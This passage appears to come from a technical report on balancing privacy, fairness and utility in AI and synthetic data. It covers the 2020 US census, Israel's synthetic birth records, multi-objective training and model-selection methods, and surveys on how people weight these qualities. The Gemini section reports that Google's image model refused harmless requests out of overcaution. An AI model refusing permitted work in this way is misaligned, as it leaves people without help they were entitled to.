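The US Census Bureau has a legal duty to keep people's answers confidential, and states use its counts to draw election districts. *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* (Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Bureau tried to meet both needs in 2020. The algorithm adds noise to counts at six levels, from the whole country down to single blocks. Starting at the national level, it then adjusts the noisy counts so that none is negative, the parts add up to the whole, and each state's total population is exact. It then writes out one synthetic record per person, and the Bureau computes its published tables from these records.

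A committee of senior Bureau officials chose the privacy budget and how to divide it. Through 2020, the Bureau tested the algorithm on 2010 census data with a small, fixed budget. That budget was ε = 4.0 for people and 0.5 for housing, according to the Census Bureau's *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021). Many data users said the errors were unacceptably high, and the Bureau replied in *New DAS Phase* that the fixed budget had caused them. In April 2021 it raised the total to 12.2. In June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced a final total of 19.61, with 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing.

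At ε = 19.61, the factor e^ε is about 330 million, so the basic inequality provides almost no guarantee. Abowd and colleagues warn against judging the system by a single ε, because their version of differential privacy gives a range of (ε, δ) pairs. The Census Bureau quoted ε for a δ of one in ten billion. Adding the figures for people and housing also overstates the total. For the April budget, the sum is 12.2, but converting the two together gives 11.14. However, the 19.61 covers only the redistricting data, and the Bureau chose separate settings for a later file with more detailed tables.

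In the April version, the Bureau gave blocks 51% of the budget for people, block groups 17%, states 15%, counties 8%, and tracts and the whole country 5% each. It then divided each level's share among different counts. County population totals got about 2.5% of the budget for people, which implies noise with a standard deviation of about six people per county before the later adjustments. Six people is 1% of the population of a county of 600, but a negligible share in a county of 600,000.

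The Bureau had tuned this division to an accuracy target for redistricting. In at least 95% of areas, the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population had to stay within five percentage points of its real value. This target is a poor measure of accuracy for smaller groups in the same area, and much of the criticism was about them. Data users reported that counts for tribal areas had become less accurate, that errors differed between large and small places and between racially mixed and uniform ones, and that statistics on race needed to improve overall.

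The Bureau responded partly by raising the privacy-loss budget, which allowed more accurate counts but weakened privacy protection. Most of the increase between April and June went to counts of total population and of race and ethnicity for block groups and larger areas. The Bureau also improved the method in ways that did not weaken privacy.

Tribal areas were a particular problem because they often cross other boundaries, so their totals have to be added up from separate noisy counts. The Navajo Nation covers parts of many counties in three states. Adding up 25 such counts gives five times as much noise as measuring the total once. The Bureau had already given tribal land its own branch in each state's hierarchy, and it now changed the hierarchy again to bring these areas closer to the levels it measures directly.

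The errors in small places came largely from the ban on negative counts, which, as in PrivBayes, inflates small counts at the expense of larger ones. Abowd and colleagues attribute this bias to the requirement to produce a record for each person, not to differential privacy. They reduced it by setting the large totals first and then filling in the details. The Bureau could have avoided the problem by publishing only noisy tables, but its existing software needed individual records.

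The Bureau refused a request for nearly perfect counts in every block because it could not provide them and also protect people's answers. After the decision, data users asked how to judge the result, and the Bureau published error measures for reservations, counties with under 1,000 people and towns with under 500, among others, in *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* (2021). *Census TopDown* (2022), an outside study of the effects on redistricting, calls the algorithm's overall privacy guarantees poorly understood.

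In June 2026 the US Secretary of Commerce banned the Bureau from adding noise to its statistics. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reported that the Bureau might publish less data for redistricting and other uses as a result. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, a letter that many other researchers signed, objected that the order would lead to fewer or less useful statistics, weaker protection, or both. The Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) warned of losses in the same minority statistics that critics had wanted to improve. By August, Bureau officials had conceded that the rule would make some data impossible to publish, according to Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Officials Field Questions About Politicization and Data Loss*. The reconstruction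 theorems suggest the same outcome, because an agency that can't add noise has to limit how many detailed counts it publishes.

### Israel's birth records

In February 2024, Israel's Ministry of Health released synthetic records of 165,915 births from 2014. In *Differentially Private Release of Israel's National Registry of Live Births*, Hod and Canetti (2024) describe how they designed the release with ministry officials and two outside medical researchers. Their list of participants includes no mothers or patient groups.

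Hod and Canetti first suggested publishing noisy statistics, the usual approach, but the officials wanted a table with one row per birth. The officials also rejected synthetic data at first, because medical researchers distrust it and the public might think the government was hiding the truth behind "fake" records. They accepted it after Hod and Canetti added a rule that at least 95% of the released records must each pair up with a different, similar real record. Other officials insisted that no released row be unique, even though the formal guarantee did not require this.

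The pairing rule makes the data look more trustworthy, but Hod and Canetti acknowledge that it may not make any statistic more accurate. An audit like IBM's, which scores privacy by distance from the real records, would give the release a worse privacy score for its similarity to them.

The participants agreed on eight acceptance criteria, and the release had to meet all of them.

| Measure | Limit | Reported result |
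|---|---|---|
| Largest error in any count, as a share of all births | 1% | 0.44% |
| Largest ratio between real and released counts in one column | 1.4 | 1.28 |
| Error in average number of births per mother so far | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Error in average birth weight | 100 g | 28.6 g |
| Error in average length of pregnancy | 1 week | 0.06 weeks |
| Error in regression coefficients | 30 | 27.2 |
| Error in regression predictions | 5 g | 0.35 g |
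| Records without a similar real partner | 5% | 3.9% |

The errors in averages are the largest in any group tested. Hod and Canetti also added noise to the results, because exact results could leak information. This noise is why one error is negative.

Hod and Canetti had wanted to drop the criterion on ratios because it needed so much noise that a bad dataset might pass by luck, but the officials insisted that users needed it. Hod and Canetti therefore capped the ratio at 2, which reduced the noise. They also lowered the limit for passing from 2 to 1.4, so that a dataset with a ratio at the cap would have only about a 5% chance of wrongly passing.

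The criteria protect common groups better than rare ones. An error of 0.44% is about 730 births, so the data could badly misrepresent or omit a combination such as very young mothers with very premature babies without exceeding the limit. The ratio criterion prevents this only for single columns.

Hod and Canetti used public data on US births to determine what privacy budget they needed. At ε = 1, the quality was too low. They looked for the smallest budget that gave at least a 10% chance of meeting all the criteria in one attempt, and kept the total below 10 because that was in the middle of the range for earlier releases. They allocated ε = 4 to the generator, PrivBayes, and 0.99 to the tests. The program generated new datasets until one passed, using a technique that needs only twice the budget of a single attempt, however many attempts it takes, so the total was 2 × 4.99 = 9.98.

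They accept that this guarantee is weak and rely on evidence about practical attacks. They also kept the trained generator secret. The limit of 10 is a precedent, not an estimate of how likely anyone is to identify a mother.

A narrow release made the criteria easier to meet. It covers one year and six columns out of dozens, with ages and weights grouped into ranges. Using a single year left the generator with fewer relationships to learn. Hod and Canetti also left out twins and other multiple births, about 4.6% of the total, so that protecting a birth would be the same as protecting a baby. Some omissions had reasons other than privacy or accuracy. Officials had chosen most of the columns before the project began, and the column for population group had too many missing values. Without that column, users cannot compare births across ethnic groups or check whether the synthetic data represent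 those groups equally well.

### Google's pause of Gemini images

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Gizmodo (2024) reported that users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and that Gemini had apparently refused to generate images of white people. Elon Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", and an Indian minister raised a possible breach of India's technology laws, according to Eastern Mirror (2024).

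In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned Gemini's image generator to show a range of people, since a user anywhere in the world who asks for football players may not want them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning did not account for requests where a range is clearly wrong, such as those about a particular historical setting. Separately, the model had become too cautious and refused some harmless requests, much like the refusals that Deniz and colleagues measured.

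Raghavan promised extensive testing before the feature returned. He gave no figures on how often either failure occurred or how varied the images were before the tuning, so outsiders cannot tell how much accuracy Google lost for a given gain in diversity. Google was also defending its own product in the post, although its account fits the pictures that users shared.

Diversity and historical accuracy do not have to conflict here, because they apply to different requests. A model that distinguished between these requests could show a varied football team and accurate Vikings, so the historical errors came from a flawed method. When a request does not specify a demographic group, such as a request for a surgeon, Google would still have to choose between showing groups equally and matching their real proportions.

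## How weights enter training and model choice

Organizations and researchers have acted on their priorities at different stages. Google tuned its image generator to show a range of people, the US Census Bureau fixed a privacy budget before producing its tables, and Hod and Canetti's program generated datasets of synthetic birth records until one met every criterion. A priority can be a penalty during training, a hard limit, a rule for choosing among saved models, or a setting the user changes when running the model. These methods can lead to different compromises.

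### Penalties and hard limits

Developers who use a penalty train the model to minimise

L(θ) + λ · U(θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L is the ordinary training error, U measures something unwanted, such as a gap between groups, and λ is the weight on U. Some of the fairness corrections that Angelozzi and Arcolezi describe work this way. With several objectives, the formula becomes a weighted sum, w₁L₁(θ) + w₂L₂(θ) + … Researchers call this scalarisation because it combines the objectives into one number. *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019) calls the weighted sum the most common way to train one model for several tasks, although even experienced practitioners can find the weights hard to choose.

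A penalty influences every step of training, so it can produce models that ordinary training would never reach. But it doesn't guarantee any particular result, and a small change in λ can have a large effect. In the earlier hiring example, the groups' hiring rates differ by 30 percentage points, and each point that the generator removes from this gap moves its output half a point further from the real table. If λ is below 0.5, closing the gap increases the distance from the real table by more than it reduces the penalty, so the best generator leaves all 30 points. If λ is above 0.5, the best generator removes the gap completely. No value of λ makes a gap of 10 points the single best answer.

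A hard limit can produce that compromise. Developers minimise L(θ) subject to U(θ) ≤ τ, where τ is the largest gap they will accept. If τ is 10 points, the best generator has a gap of exactly 10 points and a distance of 0.10 from the real table. Engineers call this the "ε-constraint" method, as in *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026). The ε in that name is a limit on any objective, not the privacy budget.

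Unlike a penalty, a limit doesn't reward a model for doing better than required. Several limits together can also rule out every available model. Hod and Canetti, for example, had to loosen their privacy limit to meet their error limits.

In practice, differential privacy acts as a limit. Developers normally choose ε and set the noise, clipping and number of steps in advance to meet it. Because the guarantee comes from the training procedure, they cannot measure ε from a half-trained model and penalise it as they would a gap between groups. They could penalise closeness to the training records, but that would give no formal guarantee.

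### Choosing among saved models

Developers can also train first and apply the weights afterwards. They save checkpoints during training, score each one, and keep

t* = the checkpoint t with the highest S(t; w),

where S combines the scores using the weights w. In the IBM audit, w was the trust profile. This method is cheap and works with any measure, including ones that are hard to build into training, such as the number of exact copies. A hospital that changes its priorities can choose again without retraining. However, it can only choose among models that training has already produced, and no set of weights can give a formal privacy guarantee to a generator trained without one.

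Different weights may also lead to the same choice. Belgodere and colleagues used ten trust profiles to select checkpoints for their intensive-care data. For the non-private generator that drew each entry from all possible values, six profiles led to the same checkpoint. For the private version of that generator, the ten profiles led to only two different checkpoints.

The formula for S matters as well as the weights. Suppose training produces three models with utility and privacy scores of (0.9, 0.1), (0.45, 0.45) and (0.1, 0.9). All three are on the Pareto front, but the middle one never has the highest weighted arithmetic mean. If utility has weight w, the first model scores 0.1 + 0.8w, the last scores 0.9 − 0.8w and the middle one scores 0.45. The middle model beats the first only if w is below about 0.44, and beats the last only if w is above about 0.56.

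Other rules can pick it. The table gives the results with equal weights.

| Rule | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.45, 0.45) | (0.1, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (higher is better) | **0.50** | 0.45 | **0.50** |
| Geometric mean (higher is better) | 0.30 | **0.45** | 0.30 |
| Distance from perfect scores (lower is better) | 0.64 | **0.55** | 0.64 |
| Largest weighted shortfall (lower is better) | 0.45 | **0.275** | 0.45 |

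The geometric mean picks the middle model whenever the weight on utility is between about 32% and 68%. Angelozzi and Arcolezi used the distance rule to compare fairness corrections.

The last row is the weighted worst-case rule, or Chebyshev rule. It picks the model with the smallest value of

max over i of wᵢ · (zᵢ − sᵢ),

where sᵢ is the model's score on dimension i and zᵢ is an ideal score, here 1. *GaussianPSL* (2025) reports that this rule can find every model on a Pareto front, whatever the front's shape, if the weights are right. The geometric mean cannot. If the middle model scored only 0.25 on both dimensions, it would still be on the front, but no weights would make the geometric mean choose it. The equally weighted Chebyshev rule still would, because its shortfall of 0.375 is smaller than the others' 0.45.

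*An Algorithm for Identifying Interpretable Subgroups With Elevated Treatment Effects* (2025) uses geometry to explain why a weighted sum can miss models that a Chebyshev score can find. On a graph of the two scores, points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the best model is the last available point the line touches as it moves outwards. The line cannot reach a point that sits in a dent between two others. Points with the same Chebyshev value form a right-angled corner, which can fit into the dent.

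The Chebyshev rule has drawbacks too. It counts only the largest shortfall, so with equal weights it cannot distinguish a model scoring (0.9, 0.5) from one scoring (0.5, 0.5), even though the first dominates the second. It also needs an ideal score for each dimension, which developers often don't know. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) estimated the ideal scores as training went on. Of the rules it tested, a smoothed version of the Chebyshev rule worked most reliably on fronts with deep dents.

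### When weighted sums miss balanced models

The same problem can arise during training, where the candidates are all the models that a network could become. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian et al., 2023) studies simple linear networks that predict several quantities from the same inputs through a shared middle layer. If that layer has at least as many units as there are quantities, the network can predict each quantity as well as a separate linear model could. The Pareto front is then a single point, and any choice of weights leads to it. If the layer is narrower, the tasks have to share its limited capacity, and the front usually has dents.

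Hu and colleagues proved that, for the narrowest and the widest of these competing cases, a weighted sum can reach the whole front only under a condition that rarely holds. They also trained a network with a one-unit middle layer to predict three torques in robot arms, using 100,000 random sets of weights. The results clustered around networks good at one or two of the tasks, leaving much of the centre of the front empty. Two specialised training methods, which look for steps that improve all the tasks at once, did find balanced networks.

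One remedy is to choose between two models at random. In the three-model example, a coin toss between the first and last models gives an average of 0.5 on both dimensions, which beats the middle model's 0.45. Rejecting the middle model, as the arithmetic mean does, is therefore correct if only averages matter. Considering only averages may be reasonable for a service that answers millions of small requests, but it is less reasonable for a hospital that releases one dataset, because the coin toss gives it an even chance of either exposing its patients badly or publishing nearly useless data.

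Despite these theorems, simple weighting has done well in many experiments. Hu and colleagues cite work by Kurin and colleagues and by Xin and colleagues in which carefully tuned weighted sums matched or beat specialised methods on modern networks. *AutoScale* (2025) gives the same assessment and describes finding good weights efficiently as the main unsolved problem. Large networks may have enough capacity that their tasks compete less, but Hu and colleagues say that no theory yet explains why weighting works so well on them. Extra capacity would not resolve conflicts that follow from definitions, such as the one in the hiring example.

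Weighted sums also have better theoretical support for one common way of tuning language models, which rewards a model for good replies and penalises it for moving too far from the original model. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that a weighted sum reaches the whole front in an idealised version of this problem, where the model can give any probability to any reply. A language model already chooses its replies at random, so it can act as a mixture of other policies.

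Even then, equal changes in the weights do not produce equal changes in behaviour. For a single prompt, Jiang and colleagues give the best probability of each reply as proportional to

(original probability) · exp((w·R₁ + (1 − w)·R₂)/β),

where R₁ and R₂ are the reply's two scores and β is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. Suppose two replies start out equally likely, a helpfulness score favours one by a point, a safety score favours the other by a point, and β is 0.1. With equal weights, the model gives the more helpful reply half the time. At a helpfulness weight of 60% it gives that reply 88% of the time, and at 70% it does so 98% of the time. Raising the weight from 70% to 100% then changes almost nothing.

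SURF measures how far apart the resulting models are and adjusts the weights to space them evenly. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, it cut the ratio of the largest gap to the smallest from 5.9 to 2.9, though the second figure varied widely. This makes it easier to offer people a useful range of models, but each model still needs its own training.

### Merging separately tuned models

A method that trains for one fixed preference has to train again when the preference changes, as *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026) points out. Merging avoids this. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start with one pretrained model and make a copy for each objective. They tune each copy for its own objective, then average the copies' parameters:

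θ(λ) = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, with the weights λ adding up to 1.

A user who wants a different balance only has to change λ. Averaging the copies' parameters can give intermediate behaviour because the copies start from the same pretrained model and stay close to each other. There is no general reason to expect this of any two networks, and averaging usually fails if they were trained from scratch.

Rame and colleagues tested this on a language model with seven billion parameters that summarised news stories and Reddit posts, with completeness and factual accuracy as the two objectives. They compared the merged models with models trained separately for each set of weights, measuring how far each group fell short of an ideal point. Merging did about as well as separate training and needed only two training runs. On news, the shortfall was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for separate training, and on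 Reddit posts it was 1.176 and 1.186.

Merging did much worse in the Reddit test by Jiang and colleagues, which used a model with half a billion parameters. They measured hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a set of models equals or beats. Merged models reached 0.75, compared with 3.76 for separate models trained with evenly spaced weights. The experiments differ in several ways, so model size may not explain the worse result. A developer should test some intermediate settings before relying on merging.

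Training with differential privacy can make models harder to merge. *When Privacy Hurts Mergeability* (2026) reports that models tuned this way for different tasks lose more utility when merged than their individual losses would suggest. The private models drift further from their common starting point and become more sensitive to small parameter changes, so they interfere with each other more. A strict privacy limit during training can therefore make merging less effective as a control for users later.

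### Putting the weights in the prompt

Developers can also train one model that takes the weights as input along with the prompt. The model then gives π(y | x, w), the probability of reply y given prompt x and weights w. During training, the program varies w and rewards each reply according to the current w.

He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, trained such a model, called MOC, with eleven evenly spaced settings from 0% to 100%. Training also penalises MOC when its average scores differ from the weights, so each weight acts partly as a target. The researchers compared MOC with Rewarded Soups and with Rewards-in-Context (RiC), an earlier method that puts target scores in the prompt and learns from labelled examples. They used Kendall's tau to measure how closely the output followed the settings. It is 1 if the outputs are in the same order as the weights and 0 if there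 is no relationship.

| Method | Order, humour and helpfulness | Order, harmlessness and helpfulness | Average hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12.2 |
| Rewarded Soups | 1.00 | 0.96 | 7.5 |
| RiC | 0.78 | 0.91 | 8.0 |

A tau of 0.78 means that about 11% of pairs were in the wrong order, and 0.96 means about 2%. All three methods followed the settings fairly well, and MOC's larger advantage was in the quality and range of its replies. Tau doesn't measure the size of a change, so a model that became only slightly funnier at each step would also score 1.00. MOC still did well with weights that were not used in training, but these were always within five points of a setting that was. He et al. scored the replies with reward models, which are trained to predict people's ratings, and not with human judges.

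Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, state the weights in plain words, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." They found that the choice of training weights matters a lot. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a very narrow range of behaviour. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps shifting training towards the weights on which the model currently performs worst.

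When someone asked which animals they could hunt for fun, MAESTRO listed some with all the weight on helpfulness, added advice about licences and local laws with equal weights, and refused to answer with all the weight on harmlessness. Training took 9 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 19 for Rewarded Soups and 102 for eleven separate models. MAESTRO had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives tested. It also stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues scored the replies with reward models not used in training, whereas RiC's results collapsed, apparently because it had learned to score well on particular reward models.

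The training is necessary because telling an ordinary model to be 80% harmless has little effect. When Lee and colleagues gave the same instructions to the base model without this training, its replies barely changed. MAESTRO's replies covered a range four to five times as wide, even for a pair of objectives it had not been trained on.

These experiments mostly concern helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, so they are only indirect evidence about the five trust dimensions. The closest match is the faithfulness of a summary to its source, which is a form of fidelity. A setting in the prompt can only trade off qualities of the reply. For example, if a model has memorised a patient's record, asking for more privacy may make it less likely to reveal the record, but the record remains in its parameters. If a provider lets users set the weight on harmlessness, they can set it to zero unless the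 provider adds a hard limit.

### Choosing a privacy level at deployment

A company that keeps its models secret can adjust the formal privacy guarantee just before release. In *Differentially Private Model Merging*, Yin, Zaheer and Li (2026) assume the company has trained several models on the same data with different privacy budgets. If a new rule requires a budget between those, the company can release either one of the models, picked at random with chosen probabilities, or a weighted average of their parameters.

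When the model to release is chosen at random, the release's δ at a given ε is at most the average of the models' δ values, weighted by each model's chance of being released. A model without differential privacy can have a δ of 1, so a hospital with 20,000 patients that wants δ below 1/20,000 can include such a model only if the chance of releasing it is below 1 in 20,000. Mixing models that are already private leaves more room to adjust these chances.

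Averaging models can give better results because their independent noise partly cancels out. But if the company knows only each model's privacy parameters, it cannot in general claim a stronger privacy guarantee for the average than for releasing all the models together. Yin and colleagues derived a stronger guarantee for models trained in separate DP-SGD runs, which holds only when every training step uses the whole dataset. It does not cover averaging checkpoints from one run, because they share noise, and that average cannot be guaranteed more private than the least private checkpoint.

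In image-classification tests by Yin and colleagues, both methods produced a range of privacy levels without further training, and some merged models were more accurate than any of the originals. This is compatible with the finding that privacy makes merging harder, because that finding concerned models tuned for different tasks, while Yin and colleagues merged models that had learned the same task.

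### What can still change after a release

Users can correct unfairness after a differentially private release without weakening the privacy guarantee, as long as they work only from the released data. They can likewise use adversarial training on that data to improve robustness to altered inputs.

Privacy cannot be added later in this way. Suppose a hospital reports that exactly 20 of its patients have HIV, then replaces this figure with a noisy count of 23. Anyone who saved the first figure can ignore the second. A second release can also weaken the privacy guarantee. If the hospital publishes one synthetic table with ε = 3 and later another from the same records with ε = 1, the standard guarantee for the two together is ε = 4.

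The protection can be added at any point before the release, not only during training. Adding noise to a trained generator's output can also protect people if the generator itself stays secret, though this worked poorly in the card-fraud experiment.

Corrections after release also cannot restore information the generator has lost. DP-TVAE, for example, nearly removed high earners from the Adult table, and giving the few remaining records more weight will not recover the variety of the original group. A hospital that cares about a small group of patients therefore has to preserve that group's data when it chooses the generator and the privacy budget. It can leave later users to correct for parity, but it usually cannot make them do so.

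## Who sets the weights and what a single score hides

Someone has to choose the weights, whichever method applies them. In the IBM audit, internal reviewers, governance experts and the application's owner set the trust profile. Belgodere and colleagues do not list the people whose records train the model among the participants. Officials made the main choices for the US census, and officials worked with a few researchers to make them for Israel's birth records. Other researchers have asked members of the public what they would give up.

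### Asking the public

Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 US adults for *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, asking about programs that help decide prison sentences, mortgage rates, job applications and health-insurance premiums. Each person considered four trade-offs for one of these uses, so about 100 people answered each question. Every question offered four versions of the program. In hiring, for example, they ranged from one that "strongly favors brunettes" but is otherwise correct to one that favours nobody but is highly incorrect. The table shows the share of people who preferred the first quality to the second. Privacy here means preventing membership inference, and security means resistance to tampering, which is part of robustness.

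| Preference | Prison | Mortgage | Hiring | Insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy over fairness | 80% | 75% | 68% | 78% |
| Accuracy over security | 60% | 74% | 72% | 68% |
| Fairness over privacy | 63% | 40% | 76% | 46% |
| Security over fairness | 60% | 67% | 49% | 55% |
| Privacy over security | 51% | 67% | 43% | 52% |

Most participants put accuracy first in every use. The choice between fairness and privacy was the only one in the table that differed significantly between uses. This may be partly because a leak would have revealed something different in each use: an inmate's wealth, a borrower's membership of a minority, an applicant's criminal record or a client's mental health. Some participants thought employers should know about criminal records anyway. But the results were similar when the leak revealed the same thing in all four uses, the number of women in the training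 data. Fairness came first for 73% of people in the prison case and 67% in hiring, but for fewer than half in the other two. So the use itself seems to matter, although the same people answered both questions and one answer may have influenced the other.

The wording may have made unfairness seem more acceptable. Bosri and colleagues chose "favors" to avoid loaded language, and some participants said that favouring one group was better than marginalising another. In hiring, the two differ little because applicants compete for the same job. The researchers did not test other wordings, so nobody knows how far the 80% would fall if the program "discriminated against blondes". The packages also used words such as "moderately" instead of numbers, so the answers do not show how much accuracy people would give up for a given gain in fairness.

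Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, ran a choice experiment with 829 people in the US, China, Germany and Australia. Each person chose 11 times between two AI systems for medical diagnosis, bank loans or education. Each system came with four of eleven ethical principles, such as privacy, fairness or sustainability. The researchers used these choices to estimate a weight for each principle. Privacy had the highest weight, followed by fairness, but the differences were small. If two systems differed only in that one offered privacy and the other fairness, the model predicts that 51% of people would choose the one with privacy. If the second system offered solidarity instead, one of the two least valued principles, 56% would choose the one with privacy.

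The weights varied between countries and uses. The weight on privacy was 0.37 in Australia, 0.23 in Germany and 0.08 in China, though the Chinese participants came from a different survey panel, which may explain part of the gap. Avoiding harm mattered more in medicine than in other uses, and fairness ranked first for bank loans.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Carroll and colleagues divided the participants into four groups by their choices. One group, 13% of participants, would choose privacy over solidarity 83% of the time. The largest group, 47% of participants, would do so only half the time, and responsibility was the only principle that clearly affected its choices. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this group trusts institutions to oversee AI. But the results would look much the same if its members had found the descriptions too vague or clicked through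 quickly.

People who build AI may also see it differently from the people it affects. In the survey by Bosri and colleagues, people who worked in machine learning were more willing to accept automated insurance decisions, and members of minority groups were less willing to accept automated sentencing. These were the only significant results in about two dozen comparisons, so one or both may be due to chance.

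Both studies leave out fidelity, one of the five trust dimensions, and both concern systems that make or support decisions, not generators of synthetic data. Health researchers have run more specific experiments. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* asked 3,000 people in the US to choose between medical AI systems that differed in data quality, performance, governance and oversight by clinicians. *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* gave Australians ten choices between screening programmes that differed in accuracy, privacy, representativeness and waiting time, among other things. Including waiting time let the researchers express each preference as the extra wait people would accept. A hospital that wanted to know how patients would weight the five dimensions for a synthetic table would have to run a similar study.

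### Turning answers into weights

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to combining many statistics into one index, describes three main ways to get weights from people.

The most direct way to set weights is to give each person 100 points to divide among the qualities, then average the results. This is quick and easy to explain, but it becomes tiring with more than 10 to 12 items, and the result depends on whom the organisers invite. According to the handbook, asking people how important something is also seldom reveals what they would give up to get it. A patient who gives privacy 40 points, for example, has not said how much accuracy they would sacrifice for it.

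In pairwise comparison, people say which of two qualities matters more, and by how much, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose an official says that privacy is three times as important as utility, and utility twice as important as fairness. Privacy should then be six times as important as fairness, which gives weights of 67%, 22% and 11%. If the official says directly that privacy is only three times as important as fairness, the answers are inconsistent, and the usual calculation gives compromise weights of 59%, 25% and 16%. Four comparisons are enough to weight five dimensions, but the method uses all ten because the extra answers reveal inconsistencies and reduce the effect of any single mistake.

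Choice experiments, such as the one by Carroll and colleagues, infer the weights from people's choices between whole packages. This is closer to a real decision, but the choices are still hypothetical, and the weights apply only to the range of options that people saw. The method also assumes that enough of one quality can always make up for a lack of another, which is false for someone who would not accept a leak of medical records for any benefit.

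Different methods can give quite different weights. The handbook applies several to an eight-indicator index of technological achievement in 23 countries. University enrolment in science and engineering got a weight of 13% with equal weights, 18% when experts divided points among the indicators and 25% with pairwise comparison. South Korea, which does well on this indicator, ranked fifth, fourth and second under those three methods.

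### What a weight means

The OECD points out that a weight in an average is a rate of exchange between scores, though people usually think of it as a measure of importance. In an ordinary average with equal weights, a gain of 0.1 in privacy makes up for a loss of 0.1 in utility. In a geometric mean, the rate also depends on the starting scores. If a model scores 0.8 for utility and 0.4 for privacy, a gain of about 0.06 in privacy makes up for a loss of 0.1 in utility. If the scores are the other way round, the same loss requires a gain of about 0.27, which is impossible because it would take privacy above the maximum of 1. A committee that agrees to give utility and privacy "equal importance" may not realise that it has accepted both of these rates.

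If two measures reflect the same quality, that quality gets the sum of their weights. Averaging all the metrics together also gives more weight to dimensions with more metrics. If the IBM audit had averaged all 231 metrics for the job-applicant table, utility would have had 43% of the weight and privacy less than 6%. The audit avoids this by first combining the metrics within each dimension, but the dimensions can still overlap. A generator that has learned the real patterns well will often score highly on both fidelity and utility, so equal weights may give this one ability up to 40% of the total.

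Correlation alone does not prove double counting. In the handbook's example, an index of online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, but someone could still reasonably count them as separate achievements. The same applies to fidelity and utility, which do not always rise together.

The scale of each measure can also determine which generator scores highest. For three invented generators, the table shows the accuracy of a classifier trained on each one's data and the share of training records that an attacker can identify. The last three columns give the equally weighted geometric mean of utility and privacy under three ways of scaling the same measurements.

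| Generator | Accuracy | Records exposed | Ranks in the pool | Privacy is 0 at 100% exposed | Privacy is 0 at 20% exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 19% | 0.58 | **0.85** | 0.21 |
| Y | 70% | 17% | **0.67** | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Z | 60% | 15% | 0.58 | 0.71 | **0.39** |

Each scale leads to a different choice of generator. Ranks count the 20-point difference in accuracy between X and Y and the two-point difference in exposure as one step each. The differences in privacy hardly matter on a scale from 0% to 100% exposed, but they matter more than anything else if the hospital regards 20% as completely unacceptable.

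### How a worse model can change the winner

Scores based on ranks, like those in the IBM audit, depend on which other candidates are in the pool. Suppose a hospital ranks three models, A, B and C, on two dimensions, with higher numbers better, and multiplies each model's two ranks. This orders the models as the IBM audit's geometric mean would with equal weights and one metric per dimension. Model B scores highest. Then someone adds model D, which is worse than A on both dimensions.

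| Model | Ranks before | Product before | Ranks after | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3, 1 | 3 | 4, 2 | **8** |
| B | 2, 2 | **4** | 2, 3 | 6 |
| C | 1, 3 | 3 | 1, 4 | 4 |
| D | – | – | 3, 1 | 3 |

With D included, A wins, although neither A nor B has changed and nobody would choose D. On the first dimension, D falls between A and B, so it raises A's rank but not B's. On the second, D comes last and raises both ranks by one, which doubles A's but increases B's by only half. A company could exploit this by entering a poor model to help a better one.

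Removing dominated models before ranking would prevent this reversal, but not every reversal. Suppose that instead of adding D, we replace C with a model E that has the best result on the first dimension and the worst on the second. No model dominates another. The ranks are 2 and 2 for A, 1 and 3 for B, and 3 and 1 for E, so A beats B by 4 to 3.

Such reversals happen with real models. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) ranked 15 language models on a set of history questions by accuracy, speed and length of output, then averaged the three ranks. Claude 3 Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When the researchers added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all 15, GPT-3.5 rose to fourth and Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude dropped in the speed ranking. The researchers found such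 reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects tested.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of combining rankings has some flaw of this sort. The theorem concerns elections, but it applies here if each trust dimension is a voter and each model a candidate. With at least two dimensions and three models, no method can do all of the following for every possible set of rankings:

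- produce a consistent overall ranking;
- rank one model above another if every dimension does;
- compare two models using only how each dimension ranks those two;
- avoid letting one dimension always decide.

Multiplying or averaging ranks breaks the third condition, which is why D could affect the order of A and B. Ranking by utility alone breaks only the fourth condition.

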